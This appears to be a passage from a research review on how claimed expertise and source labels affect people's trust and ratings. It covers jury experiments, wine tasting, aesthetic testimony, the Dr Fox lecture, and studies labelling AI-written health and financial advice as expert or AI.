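| Testimony | Dr Fallon's credentials | Jurors | Found for the man | Average estimate that PCBs were the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complex | Strong | 12 | 91% | 96% |
| Complex | Modest | 16 | 64% | 49% |
| Simple | Strong | 14 | 64% | 53% |
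| Simple | Modest | 12 | 83% | 70% |

When the testimony was complex, strong credentials raised the average estimate by 47 percentage points. When it was simple, Dr Fallon did slightly better with modest credentials, though not to a statistically significant degree. Cooper and colleagues speculate that jurors expected a distinguished professor to sound more technical and were disappointed when he didn't.

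These results have been influential, but they come from very few people. The paper reports a highly significant difference in verdicts for complex testimony (p = 0.001), but this seems to be a mistake. The percentages and the total of 40 verdicts for the man imply 11 of 12 jurors against 10 of 16. With those numbers, Fisher's exact test, the test named in the paper, gives p of about 0.18. A gap at least this unusual would therefore appear nearly one time in five if credentials made no difference.

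The probability estimates are stronger evidence. The effect of credentials on these estimates differed between complex and simple testimony, with a reported p below 0.001. But Cooper and colleagues randomly assigned 19 viewing groups, then analysed the jurors as if each had been assigned separately. If people in the same room reacted alike, this makes the results look more certain than they are. Credentials probably mattered more when the testimony was hard to follow, but the figure of 47 points is too uncertain to rely on.

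Credentials also cannot explain the whole pattern. In the first row of the table, the two experts had equally strong credentials and were equally hard to understand. If jurors had gone by credentials alone, they would have been undecided, but their average estimate was 96%. They would also have favoured the company when its expert had the better credentials, but they were undecided. Something else helped the man's side, perhaps sympathy for him or the evidence itself. Jurors evidently took in some of the evidence, since they got about 7 of 10 factual questions right, with no clear difference between versions.

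The simple version was easier for jurors to follow, but they still couldn't verify it. A juror who understands that PCBs gave rats cancer can't tell whether the study was sound, whether it applies to people, or whether Dr Fallon described it correctly. Credentials may have lost their effect because the jurors felt able to judge the testimony, whether or not they were. Chatbots also explain things clearly, so a user who follows every word of an answer about drug interactions may pay little attention to the source's credentials and be no better at spotting a mistake.

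Credentials still seemed to matter here even though the man's lawyers and the company's each had an expert, and the two disagreed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws in the research presented to them. A rater who compares two answers can see that they disagree but usually can't cross-examine either source.

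Jurors consider more than how impressive an expert's career is. *The “Hired Gun” Effect* reports three experiments in which jurors neither liked nor believed expert witnesses who testified often and for high fees. This was most likely to happen when the testimony was complex. Jurors' reliance on the source therefore made them less likely to believe these experts.

### Meaningless statements and unchecked titles

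Jurors had some evidence to go on, so it is hard to say how much of their trust was based on it. Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using statements that sounded profound but meant nothing. People in 24 countries read these statements, attributed either to a scientist or to a spiritual guru. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs*, a later paper that summarises the work, reports that participants across the world rated the scientist's statement as more profound. The researchers call this the Einstein effect.

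A meaningless statement has no content that could justify a higher rating, so the whole difference in ratings must come from the source. Deferring to the source isn't necessarily irrational. Someone who reads a baffling sentence by a physicist may reasonably suspect that it means something to other physicists. The participants' mistake was to think a real scientist would have said it, and the experimenters gave them good reason to think so.

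The effect was strongest among atheists, while religious participants tended to find significance in both sources. Who counts as an expert therefore depends partly on the evaluator's own views. The experiment compared two kinds of authority with each other, so the gap between them doesn't show how much either would gain over an unnamed source.

In *The Effect of Expertise Signaling when Sharing Medical Information in Opinion Dynamics*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed 180 people from 27 countries medical posts in the style of the social network X and measured how much each post changed how credible they found its claim. Some senders had "Dr." or "MD" in their display name and others had no title. Either title increased credibility by about the same amount. Whether the sender had "Dr.", "MD" or no title accounted for about 10% of the variation in how much people's ratings changed.

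A title in a display name looks like a credential, but anyone can type one, so it is closer to a chatbot's claim about its own expertise than to the qualifications that Dr Fallon gave in court. Li and colleagues also tested a medical background in the sender's profile and a link to a scientific source, and neither had a statistically significant effect. Of the three, only the link could have helped a reader check the claim. The results suggest that a two-letter title can influence readers at least as much as a link. They don't show that people ignore links, because an experiment with so few participants could easily have missed a modest effect.

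Li and colleagues then used these results to simulate how opinions spread through a network. When they added malicious users who spread the opposite of what experts believe, stopping those users from posing as experts mattered more than reducing their number.

### People also give advice too little weight

Research on advice, by contrast, suggests that people defer too little. In a typical experiment, a person estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final answer. If someone guesses that an event happened in 1850, hears an adviser say 1900, and settles on 1865, they have moved 15 of the 50 years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 30%. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people usually give advice less weight than it deserves, and Bonaccio and Dalal (2006) describe the same tendency in their review *Advice Taking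 and Decision-Making*. One likely reason is that people know why they made their own guess but see only the adviser's number.

Whether 30% is too little depends on how good the adviser is. Suppose the errors of the person and the adviser are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If the person's errors have a standard deviation of s and the adviser's of a, the final answer has an error of

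√((1 − w)²s² + w²a²),

where w is the weight on the advice. The best weight is s²/(s² + a²). For an adviser who is as accurate as the person, this is 50%, and it reduces the person's typical error to 0.71 of what it was. A weight of 30% reduces it to 0.76, which is nearly as good. If the adviser is an expert whose errors are half as large, the best weight is 80%, which reduces the error to 0.45. A weight of 30% leaves it at 0.72. Stubbornness therefore costs little among equals, but a lot when the adviser is an expert.

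The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are not gullible. In his view, they compare what they hear with what they already believe, look for good reasons, and consider whether the speaker is competent and honest. He thinks people go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad.

### How both findings can be true

Persuasion experiments compare an expert's influence with someone else's, while advice experiments compare the weight people give advice with the best weight, so the two can reach different but correct conclusions about the same behavior. Suppose a person gives a layperson's advice a weight of 10% and an expert's 30%, when the best weights would be 50% and 80%. Expertise triples the adviser's influence, but the person still gives the expert's advice less than half the best weight.

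The experiment by Li and colleagues gives real numbers of this kind. They estimated how far each post moved a reader from their initial opinion towards complete trust in the claim. Posts from senders with "Dr." in their name moved readers about 18% of the way on average, and posts from senders without a title about 0.3%. The title made nearly all the difference, yet readers mostly kept the opinion they had started with. (Whether 18% was too much or too little depends on how many people who call themselves "Dr." online are doctors, which the experiment didn't measure.)

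Even if people underweight advice, claimed expertise can still decide a preference comparison. Someone estimating a date can adjust their first guess slightly, but a rater comparing two answers has to pick one. Suppose a rater thinks two answers about a drug are equally likely to be right, and the words "As a clinical pharmacologist" raise the rater's estimate for one of them to only 52%. The rater will still pick that answer, and the recorded choice will be the same as if the rater had been certain.

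Participants in the two kinds of experiment also tend to start from different positions. In advice experiments, they usually have their own estimate to defend. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, found that people who could recall relevant information used it to criticise a message they disagreed with and changed their opinions little. People who could recall little seemed to rely on external cues and changed their opinions more. Kumkale and colleagues' pooled data suggest a similar limit. People's ability and motivation to think changed the effect of the source's credibility only when they had no existing opinion and couldn't form one from the message.

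People evaluating an answer they can't verify often have no view of their own about the subject. The person with the ibuprofen question, for example, has no view about the interaction and can't form one from the two answers. A pharmacist rating the same answers would know a lot about the subject, and might well be too slow to accept a correct answer that contradicted what they knew. Deference is therefore likely to be strongest among the people least able to judge the content.

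This is compatible with Mercier's argument that people look for signs of competence and honesty. Jurors do so when they give weight to a professor's 45 articles or distrust one who is paid a large fee. But this caution is only as reliable as the signs, and an unchecked "Dr." in a display name was enough to make a medical claim more credible.

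## Do people defer to experts about quality as well as fact?

The ibuprofen question has a correct answer, even if the person asking it can't find out what it is. But people also ask chatbots for poems, essays, philosophical arguments and life advice, and developers ask raters which of two poems is better. Later events may reveal that an answer about a drug was wrong, but they probably won't show an evaluator that she preferred the worse poem.

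In *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time*, Robson examines the claim that the surest test of a work's quality is whether people still admire it long after its author has died. A rater with five minutes can't use this test, and it isn't independent of opinion, since a work survives because other people thought it good. Robson argues that the claim conflicts with another influential claim about how people should judge art.

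### Hume's judges and blind wine tasting

In his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume asks how one judgement of taste can be better than another if taste is a matter of feeling. He answers that the standard is the joint verdict of "true judges", critics who have good sense and a delicate taste, have practised on many works and compared them, and are free of prejudice. Hume thought such critics were rare, but he also thought that whether someone has these traits is a question of fact that other people can settle with evidence.

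Hume illustrates delicate taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine and both call it good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the cask is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. The key proves that both men could detect things other drinkers missed, but not that the wine was good. A layperson who accepts their verdict on the wine has to assume that people with sharper palates also prefer better wine.

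Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008), in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, give some reason to doubt that wine experts' preferences help anyone else. They analysed 6,175 ratings by 506 volunteers at 17 tastings in the United States. The 523 wines cost between $1.65 and $150 a bottle, and neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew anything about a wine except its colour. About 12% of the tasters had some training, such as a sommelier course. The results imply that if one wine cost ten times as much as another, untrained tasters would score the more expensive wine about four points lower on a 100-point scale, while trained tasters would score it about seven points higher.

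The difference between trained and untrained tasters is fairly clear (p = 0.015), but the evidence that trained tasters prefer expensive wine is weaker (p = 0.095). Price and training together explained only about 0.5% of the variation in ratings. Still, an untrained drinker who chose more expensive wine would on average enjoy it slightly less. Laypeople who disagree with experts about a drug interaction are probably wrong, but it is much less obvious that someone who prefers the $10 bottle has made a mistake. Goldstein and colleagues leave open whether the trained tasters acquired their taste or were born with it.

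They also describe experiments by Roman Weil, who gave tasters three glasses, two of them holding the same wine, and asked which was the odd one out. When the wines came from a good and a bad vintage, 41% answered correctly, against 33% for guessing. Those who answered correctly were about as likely to prefer the bad vintage as the good one. If a share q of tasters could tell the wines apart and the rest guessed, then q + (1 − q)/3 = 0.41, so q is about 12%. Most of the tasters who answered correctly were therefore guessing. Their even split in preference is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessers would split evenly between the vintages whatever the wines were like.

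In a brain-imaging study by Plassmann and colleagues, people tasted some of the same wines more than once at different stated prices, and they found a wine more pleasant when they thought it cost more. A price is not a claim of expertise, though critics' ratings can raise it. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues told some people that a beer contained vinegar before they tasted it, and told others after they tasted it but before they rated it. Those who knew beforehand gave lower ratings, so the information seems to have changed how the beer tasted as well as what people were willing to say about it. If an author's name affects readers in the same way, telling raters to ignore it would not remove the effect, because the poem would already have seemed better to them.

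### Calling a work good on someone's word

Philosophers have asked whether people should defer about quality at all. They call this the problem of aesthetic testimony and usually restrict it to cases where someone says, for example, that a film is excellent but gives no reasons. Pessimists think a person who hasn't seen the film can't legitimately adopt this view, while optimists think they can if the speaker is reliable enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) traces the pessimist view to Kant, who wrote in 1790 that a hundred voices praising a poem could not make a man agree, in his innermost judgement, that it was beautiful.

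Hopkins (2011), in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, distinguishes two forms of pessimism. The first holds that another person's word can't give you knowledge that a film is good. The second holds that it can, but that some further rule forbids you to form a belief that way. Hopkins thinks the second is more promising. If nobody could know whether a film is good, there would be little point in watching it to find out. If critics disagree so much that none is reliable, you have the same reason to distrust yourself. And if a friend's recommendations have nearly always matched your own later opinion, ordinary induction suggests that the next film they recommend is good too, yet many pessimists would still feel that you shouldn't believe it is excellent until you have watched it.

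The rule might require you to grasp what makes the work good or, as the philosopher Richard Wollheim proposed, to have experienced the work yourself. Hopkins argues that a rule can forbid people to believe what they are in a position to know, since specialists already follow such rules. For example, a philosopher may be sure that a colleague has solved a problem but still not adopt the solution before working through the argument.

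People often choose films on friends' recommendations, and Hopkins accepts that this is reasonable. They can't watch every film before choosing one, and choosing at random is risky, so he thinks the rule doesn't apply until they have seen the film. If they still can't decide then whether it was any good, he thinks they should give the friend's opinion no weight and remain undecided.

A rater who has read two poems and can't choose between them is in nearly the same position, except that a preference comparison may not let them remain undecided. Unlike the filmgoer, the rater loses nothing by choosing at random, which weakens the argument that the rule lapses here too and the rater may pick the poem by the acclaimed author. Random choices between evenly matched poems also cancel out over many comparisons, whereas choosing by the author's name would consistently favor acclaimed authors.

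Optimists reply that pessimists haven't shown that such a rule exists. Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, argues that no pessimist argument defeats a plausible form of optimism, though she thinks optimists still have to explain why pessimism is tempting. Simion and Kelp, in *Aesthetic Disagreement, Aesthetic Testimony, and Defeat*, argue that pessimism faces a problem if other people's disagreement can undermine a judgement of taste. This seems persuasive, because it would be strange if a critic's opinion could give you a reason to doubt that a film was good but never a reason to believe it.

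The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes ways to explain the reluctance to defer without a special rule. Aaron Meskin thinks that people who praise art are often unreliable, because of snobbery or lack of education. The philosopher Wallbank argues that listeners can't find out how reliable a critic is. If a critic likes the same paintings as you, that shows your tastes are similar, not that either of you has good taste.

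### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018), Nguyen asks whether someone who wants to defer could find the right expert. Some fields produce results that outsiders can check. Few people understand aeronautical engineering, but anyone can see that planes rarely crash, which is a reason to trust the engineers' licences. Particle physics has no such test of its own, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and outsiders can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if it has neither a test that outsiders can use nor a link to a field that has one. In such a field, only people with some expertise can recognise an expert. Nguyen's main candidates are morality and aesthetics, and perhaps philosophy.

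The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral advice is useless because only people who don't need a moral expert can identify one. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere between being unable to identify an expert and not needing one. He imagines a friend, Xiu, who keeps pointing out details in artworks that he had missed. Seeing them changes his view of the work, which gives him reason to think she is more perceptive than he is.

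This method relies on the user's own judgement being roughly sound. Someone with bad moral judgement will be impressed by bad advisers, who will then make that judgement worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. He also argues that an island can't have a licence that everyone accepts, because people with different sensibilities will choose different experts. An outsider can confirm that a poet has a degree in creative writing, but not that the examiners could recognise a good poem.

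Poems fit Nguyen's description well, although anyone can check whether a sonnet has 14 lines. Essays fit it less well. A reader can look up an essay's facts, and a researcher can quiz readers to see whether it explains them clearly, but neither test measures insight or style. Philosophical arguments also fit only partly. Logic can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but judging whether the premises are plausible takes philosophical skill.

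Medical advice can be checked against whether patients recover, although one patient's experience proves little. Advice about whether to leave a job is harder to check, because the person sees how only one of the choices turns out and may change their mind about what counts as a good outcome.

Chatbots weaken one of the methods Nguyen recommends. In another of his examples, a friend explains his moral intuitions better than he can, which suggests that she understands them more deeply. A chatbot can write an articulate defence of almost any intuition a user types in, so users with opposite views could each conclude that it had unusually good judgement.

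### An actor and a meaningless equation

In 1970, a group of psychologists and psychiatrists heard a lecture called "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", according to EdCentral's *The Dr Fox Effect*. The lecturer, "Dr Myron L. Fox", was an actor with invented credentials. Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly, who published the study in 1973, had coached him to fill the talk with contradictions, made-up words and irrelevant jokes. Knight (1977) explains in *The Dr. Fox Effect* that they wanted to know whether an impressive enough lecture could make experienced students feel that they had learned something from meaningless content. Fifty-five people saw the lecture live or on video, and most of their questionnaire answers were favourable.

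This famous study provides little evidence about credentials because nobody heard the same talk from a lecturer without them. The good ratings may have come from the lecturer's title, the technical vocabulary or the actor's charm. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad repeated the study with the original video and rejected the conclusion that the lecture had seduced students into thinking they had learned something. The original questionnaire did not separate enjoying a lecture from believing that it taught you something very well.

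In a later experiment, whose abstract is reproduced in Discover magazine, 207 students saw lectures that varied separately in delivery and amount of content, and took a 26-question test. Students who saw more expressive lectures gave higher ratings and also scored better on the test, so their ratings were partly right. But the ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was dull. When the lecturer was expressive, students who had been taught less didn't rate the lecture lower, even though they scored lower on the test.

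*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) isolated one feature of expert style, the use of equations. Eriksson recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. Each rated, from 0 to 100, the quality of the research in two real abstracts, one on food sharing and one on the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson randomly chose one of the two abstracts and added a sentence with an equation that came from an unrelated paper on reaction times and made no sense in either abstract.

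| Field of rater's degree | Average gain from the equation | Standard deviation | Raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other fields, such as education | 13.9 | 23.3 | 31 |
| Humanities or social science | 6.6 | 21.2 | 84 |
| Medicine | 3.0 | 16.0 | 16 |
| Mathematics, science or technology | −1.3 | 19.2 | 69 |
| All raters | 4.7 | 21.0 | 200 |

For raters from the humanities and social sciences, the average gain from the equation is 0.31 standard deviations. Each person rated both abstracts, so if the gains follow a normal distribution, about 62% of these raters would score the abstract with the equation higher. The equation influenced raters who had read over 100 reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. The medical group is too small to show whether the equation influences doctors.

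Training in mathematics is the obvious explanation for the difference between fields, but Eriksson did not test it, and people who choose science degrees may differ in other ways. He cites a similar experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, in which irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists. In Eriksson's experiment, unlike with wine, it is clear which group was right, because the equation was meaningless and should not have raised anyone's rating. Judgements of quality can therefore contain errors that experts recognise, even when no test could give the correct overall score.

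### The same poem by a different author

Bar-Hillel and colleagues (2012), in *A Rose by Any Other Name*, found that readers rated a poem more highly when it was attributed to a well-regarded poet. They concluded that the name made the poem seem better to readers, who weren't merely pretending to admire it. This resembles the beer experiment. A poet's reputation is closer to a credential than an equation is, because it depends on what others have said about the poet's work.

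More recent experiments mostly compare human and AI authors. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (2025), Haverals and Martin used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, along with versions by GPT-4. The 556 human participants saw the passages with no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. Haverals and Martin estimated a bias of 13.7 percentage points in favour of passages labelled as human. (They found a larger bias in AI judges.)

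This is evidence that authorship labels affect judgements of literary quality, but not that readers defer to expertise. Readers were told only that a person had written the passage, not that the person was a distinguished writer, and they may have been marking down the AI more than rewarding the human. The effect also isn't clearly a mistake. The danger of a drug interaction doesn't depend on who describes it, but a reader may reasonably value a poem about grief more if its author has lost someone.

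Experts and lay readers can also disagree when neither group is told which passages are AI-written. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked 159 people to compare passages in which trained writers and AI imitated the same acclaimed authors. When the AI had only a prompt, readers with training in creative writing strongly preferred the human passages, while lay readers' preferences were mixed. When the researchers had further trained the AI on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passages too. Because the experts judged without labels and changed their preference when the writing changed, a fixed dislike of AI writing does not explain their first verdict.

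None of these experiments shows whether people defer more about quality than about fact. Comparing their effect sizes would not answer the question, because they use different labels, scales and participants. The medical experiments by Reis and colleagues provide slightly better evidence, because the same readers rated both reliability, a matter of fact, and empathy, which is closer to a matter of quality. The physician label raised both ratings.

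People may defer to experts more about poems than about facts because nothing will ever prove their judgment of a poem wrong, or less because they regard their own taste as authoritative. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same evaluators factual answers and creative texts that they find equally hard to judge, and randomly assigning the same source labels to both.

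## Do people rate an AI answer higher when it is presented as expert?

There are three ways to present an AI answer as expert. A company can describe the system as a specialist, such as an "AI nurse". It can put a human expert's name or title on AI-written text. Or the system can claim a credential itself, as in "As a clinical pharmacologist". Calling a system a specialist has not made its advice seem more credible on average. Attributing an answer to a human expert usually raises ratings slightly, at least compared with labeling it as AI. Neither result shows how ratings would change if the system claimed the credential itself.

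### Calling an AI system a specialist

The best test of a specialist label is *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, in which 1,502 US participants each read three conversations where a fictional person asked for health advice. The questions were whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, whether to go to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and whether to freeze eggs to preserve fertility. Each participant was told that all three replies came from the same source, which was Nurse Dobson, ChatGPT or the AI nurse. Participants read that the AI nurse was custom-trained on medical data and that ChatGPT was a general-purpose system not built for clinical use, so the descriptions favoured the AI nurse.

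The table gives average ratings. The first two columns cover the cholesterol and chest conversations. Participants rated the source's competence after reading all three conversations.

| Stated source | Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | Should the person take it? (1 to 4) | Competence of the source (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 | 5.60 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 | 4.82 |
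| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 | 4.88 |

The AI nurse came last on all three measures, though its differences from ChatGPT could be due to chance. On credibility, it scored 0.08 points below ChatGPT. Each credibility average has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference has a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.07, and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.22 to 0.06. If the specialist description helped at all, it probably added less than a tenth of a point. The licensed human nurse scored about a third of a point above ChatGPT.

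The researchers had expected the description to help, and they suggest three reasons why it didn't. Each participant saw only one source, so nobody could compare the specialist with the generalist. The AI nurse was unknown to participants, unlike ChatGPT. People may also already think that general-purpose chatbots know a lot about health.

If fame is the reason, a specialist description might still help a system that people know. A study could test this by showing everyone ChatGPT and telling only half of them that it had extra medical training. If the reason is instead that participants saw one source at a time, the label might matter more in a preference comparison, where a rater sees both answers at once.

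### Advice that people don't expect

The same experiment also varied the advice. Half the participants read the advice most people would expect, such as to cut down on saturated fat or go straight to the emergency room. The other half read accurate but surprising advice. It said full-fat dairy was fine if the person ate fewer carbohydrates, and the chest discomfort was probably acid reflux because other facts about the patient made a heart attack unlikely.

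Participants rated the expected advice 3.46 for credibility on average and the surprising advice 3.12. The gap was 0.20 points for the diet question and 0.48 for the chest question, where a mistake could be fatal. Being more careful makes some sense when the stakes are higher, but here it led participants to rate good advice lower.

The researchers conclude that the content of the message mattered more than its source. This holds for judgments of whether the person should take the advice, but content and source affected credibility about equally. The human nurse scored about 0.36 points higher on credibility than the AI sources, and expected advice scored 0.34 points higher than surprising advice.

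The human nurse's label seems to have helped about equally with surprising and unsurprising advice (p = 0.45 for a difference), even though deference is most useful when an expert says something true that a layperson would not have guessed. Participants marked down accurate, surprising advice about as much when it came from a licensed nurse as when it came from ChatGPT. None of the advice was wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether a specialist label makes people more likely to accept a mistake.

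### People who distrust doctors

Two opposite effects may have cancelled out in the average result for the AI nurse. Participants rated their agreement with four statements expressing medical scepticism, such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". More sceptical participants tended to think the AI nurse was more competent (r = 0.18), but scepticism had no clear relation to how competent they thought ChatGPT (r = −0.04) or the human nurse (r = −0.08) was. Since the AI nurse and ChatGPT scored about the same overall, the specialist description probably raised competence ratings among the most sceptical participants and lowered them somewhat among the least sceptical.

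The researchers think the AI nurse appealed to sceptics because it seemed to have medical knowledge without belonging to the medical profession. ChatGPT is also outside the profession, but its description did not suggest medical expertise. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers had not predicted the result, and a correlation of 0.18 means that scepticism explains only about 3% of the variation in the AI nurse's ratings. If the result holds up, specialist labels would most influence the people least likely to check the advice with a doctor.

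### A chatbot called Dr. Kerry

Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, gave a chatbot a doctor's title, which goes further than a job description. They recruited 120 people to chat with a friendly chatbot called Drew. After some small talk, Drew stated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, a third of the participants read a correction on a webpage, a third received one from Drew, and a third received one from a second chatbot, Dr. Kerry.

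Participants who met both chatbots rated Dr. Kerry's expertise at 5.59 out of 7 and Drew's at 4.72. Dr. Kerry had just corrected a mistake Drew made, which would make Dr. Kerry look more expert even without the title, so the title may not explain the gap.

A fairer comparison is with the group in which Drew corrected itself. That group rated Drew's expertise at 5.52, almost the same as Dr. Kerry's, and its trustworthiness at 5.59, compared with 5.29 for Dr. Kerry. So a chatbot with no title, which had made the original mistake, was rated about as highly as one called "Dr.". This comparison is also imperfect, because participants had spent several minutes with Drew and had only just met Dr. Kerry.

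The title didn't clearly make the correction more persuasive either. Belief in the myth fell by 3.00 points on a seven-point scale after Dr. Kerry's correction, 2.79 after Drew's and 2.61 after the webpage's. Judging from the published tests, each group had about 34 people, too few to rule out a real difference. By a rough calculation, Dr. Kerry's correction could have reduced belief by anywhere from 0.6 points less than Drew's to 1.1 points more.

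### A human expert's label on AI text

Attributing AI text to a human expert has had clearer effects. In the two experiments by Reis and colleagues, people found the same medical replies more reliable when they were labeled as coming from a physician rather than a chatbot. The second experiment, with 1,230 people in the UK, also measured willingness to follow the advice, which was higher with the physician label (d of at least 0.31).

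Participants in that experiment could also save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the replies. Of those who thought a physician had written the replies, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of those who thought a chatbot had. The label changed what people said about the advice but not whether they wanted to try the service. Saving a link may show only curiosity, so this is weak evidence about whether they would act on the advice.

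Labels probably have less influence in ordinary use than in these experiments, because someone skimming an answer on a phone may neither notice the label nor remember it. Reis and colleagues excluded the 137 people in the second study who could not say afterwards who the stated author was, and *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* also excluded people who failed a similar question. The results therefore describe people who noticed and remembered the label.

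Reis and colleagues used only replies that a physician had checked. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used AI answers that nobody had corrected. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had a language model answer them too. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The model wrote that surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed".

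Four physicians then judged whether each AI answer was accurate. Shekar and colleagues classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy, meaning that no physician answered "no" and at most two answered "maybe". They classed the rest as low accuracy.

Laypeople could not tell whether a doctor or an AI system had written an answer. In the first experiment, 98 people guessed the source of each answer and were right 50% to 53% of the time. They were about as confident when wrong as when right. Readers like these have to rely on the label to know the source.

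*Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes an experiment in which a hundred people rated answers, each labelled at random as coming from a doctor, an AI system or a doctor assisted by AI. Shekar and colleagues report that people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had given them.

This extra trust went to answers that mostly deserved it, so it isn't evidence that a doctor's name makes people accept bad advice. People may accept bad advice even without a doctor's name. When participants saw no labels, they rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the real doctors' answers and often said they would follow the AI advice.

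Labels can also influence people who are able to check an answer. Shekar and colleagues report that experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they didn't know the source. Perhaps knowing that an answer came from AI made the experts look harder for mistakes, or perhaps it made them like the answer less.

### Financial advice with true, false and missing labels

The financial experiment by Kapadia and colleagues shows why the choice of comparison matters. Participants in three randomly assigned groups saw a correct label, a wrong label or no label. The correct label for AI-style advice was "AI Financial Assistant". The wrong label was "Certified Financial Planner" for some people and "Online Community Forum" for others.

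The table shows how much each kind of label raised the ratings of AI-style advice compared with no label, in effect sizes (d).

| Rating | Correct AI label | Wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fit to the person's situation | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Overall quality | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Would trust the advice | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Would follow the advice | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Source seems knowledgeable | 0.04 | 0.07 |

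Of these figures, only the two for fit and the wrong label's effect on quality are statistically significant. Trust and willingness to follow the advice may still have risen, because with about 95 people in each arm, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.28.

The correct label raised ratings for fit nearly as much as the wrong one did. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having any label at all or from chance differences between the three arms, and deference to a financial planner can't explain much of it.

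The row for knowledge also suggests that thinking an expert had written the advice did not lead people to rate it higher. If it had, the source should have seemed more knowledgeable, and it hardly did. However, some of these participants thought the advice came from an online forum. The planner's label may have raised the source's apparent knowledge while the forum's label lowered it, leaving an average change close to zero.

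Analysing the two wrong labels separately would settle this. Kapadia and colleagues did so only in the exploratory analysis, where the planner's label scored 0.47 higher than no label on both fit and quality, and they warn against treating that analysis as evidence of cause and effect. If they split the mislabelled arm evenly, fewer than 50 people saw AI-style advice under the planner's label. They also made many comparisons, some of which would look impressive by chance.

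Based on the same analysis, Kapadia and colleagues suggest that an AI label makes people read more critically, while an expert label makes them more deferential. Under the AI label, participants rated planner-style advice as more readable than AI-style advice (d = 0.49) and less likely to mislead (d = 0.47). Under the planner's label, the clearest difference was in readability, and it was slightly larger (d = 0.57) than under the AI label. That is odd if the planner's label made people less attentive to the text. The idea is worth testing, but these data give it little support.

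This was also not a strong test of whether people defer to claimed expertise on answers they cannot verify, because many participants could probably judge the advice for themselves. They scored 2.66 out of 3 on average on a standard financial literacy quiz, and some scenarios had a well-known right answer, such as paying off expensive debt.

### A bonus for experts or a penalty for AI

Like Hovland and Weiss, Reis and colleagues had no group without a source label, so the physician label may have raised ratings, the chatbot label may have lowered them, or both.

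In a German experiment, 1,029 people read the same argument for getting a flu vaccine, which medical experts had written. Some read that it came from STIKO, the committee that issues Germany's vaccination recommendations. Others read that it came from ChatGPT, or from STIKO with ChatGPT's help, and the rest saw no source.

On a five-point scale of argument strength, people rated the unlabelled version 0.22 points higher than the ChatGPT version, and the STIKO version 0.40 points higher than the ChatGPT version. The expert bonus, meaning STIKO's lead over the unlabelled version, was therefore about 0.18 points and not statistically significant. For how correct the argument seemed, both the expert bonus and the AI penalty, meaning ChatGPT's shortfall against the unlabelled version, were significant. The published figures put all three gaps in correctness at 0.40, but the bonus and the penalty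 must add up to the gap between STIKO and ChatGPT, so only the order of the versions is usable. Both effects seem to be real, and the AI penalty is at least as well supported as the expert bonus.

The gap between the STIKO and ChatGPT versions was larger among people who trusted science or STIKO more. Trust in AI did not make the gap smaller. This fits the idea that some of the gap is deference, since an expert's name should matter more to people who think the expert is reliable.

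People don't always rate an answer lower when it is labeled as AI. In the financial experiment, the correct AI label either raised ratings or had no effect. Participants' experience with AI may explain the difference, since about 75% of them used AI regularly or frequently, while about half of the participants in the German experiment said they had never used a system like ChatGPT. But the experiments also differed in topic, country and date, any of which could be the reason.

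In two German experiments, people did not see AI as more impartial than a human expert. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* predicted that people would see AI advice about freezing eggs as less politically biased than a nurse's, but found no difference. In the other experiment, 1,059 people read the same information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, either from a chatbot or from a scientist answering questions online. They rated the scientist as more objective than the chatbot and also more trustworthy (5.64 against 5.11 out of 7).

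In that experiment, the difference in rated objectivity accounted statistically for nearly all of the difference in how credible the information seemed. This doesn't prove that people judged objectivity first and credibility second, because the two ratings were so closely related that people may have formed a good or bad impression of the source and given similar scores for everything.

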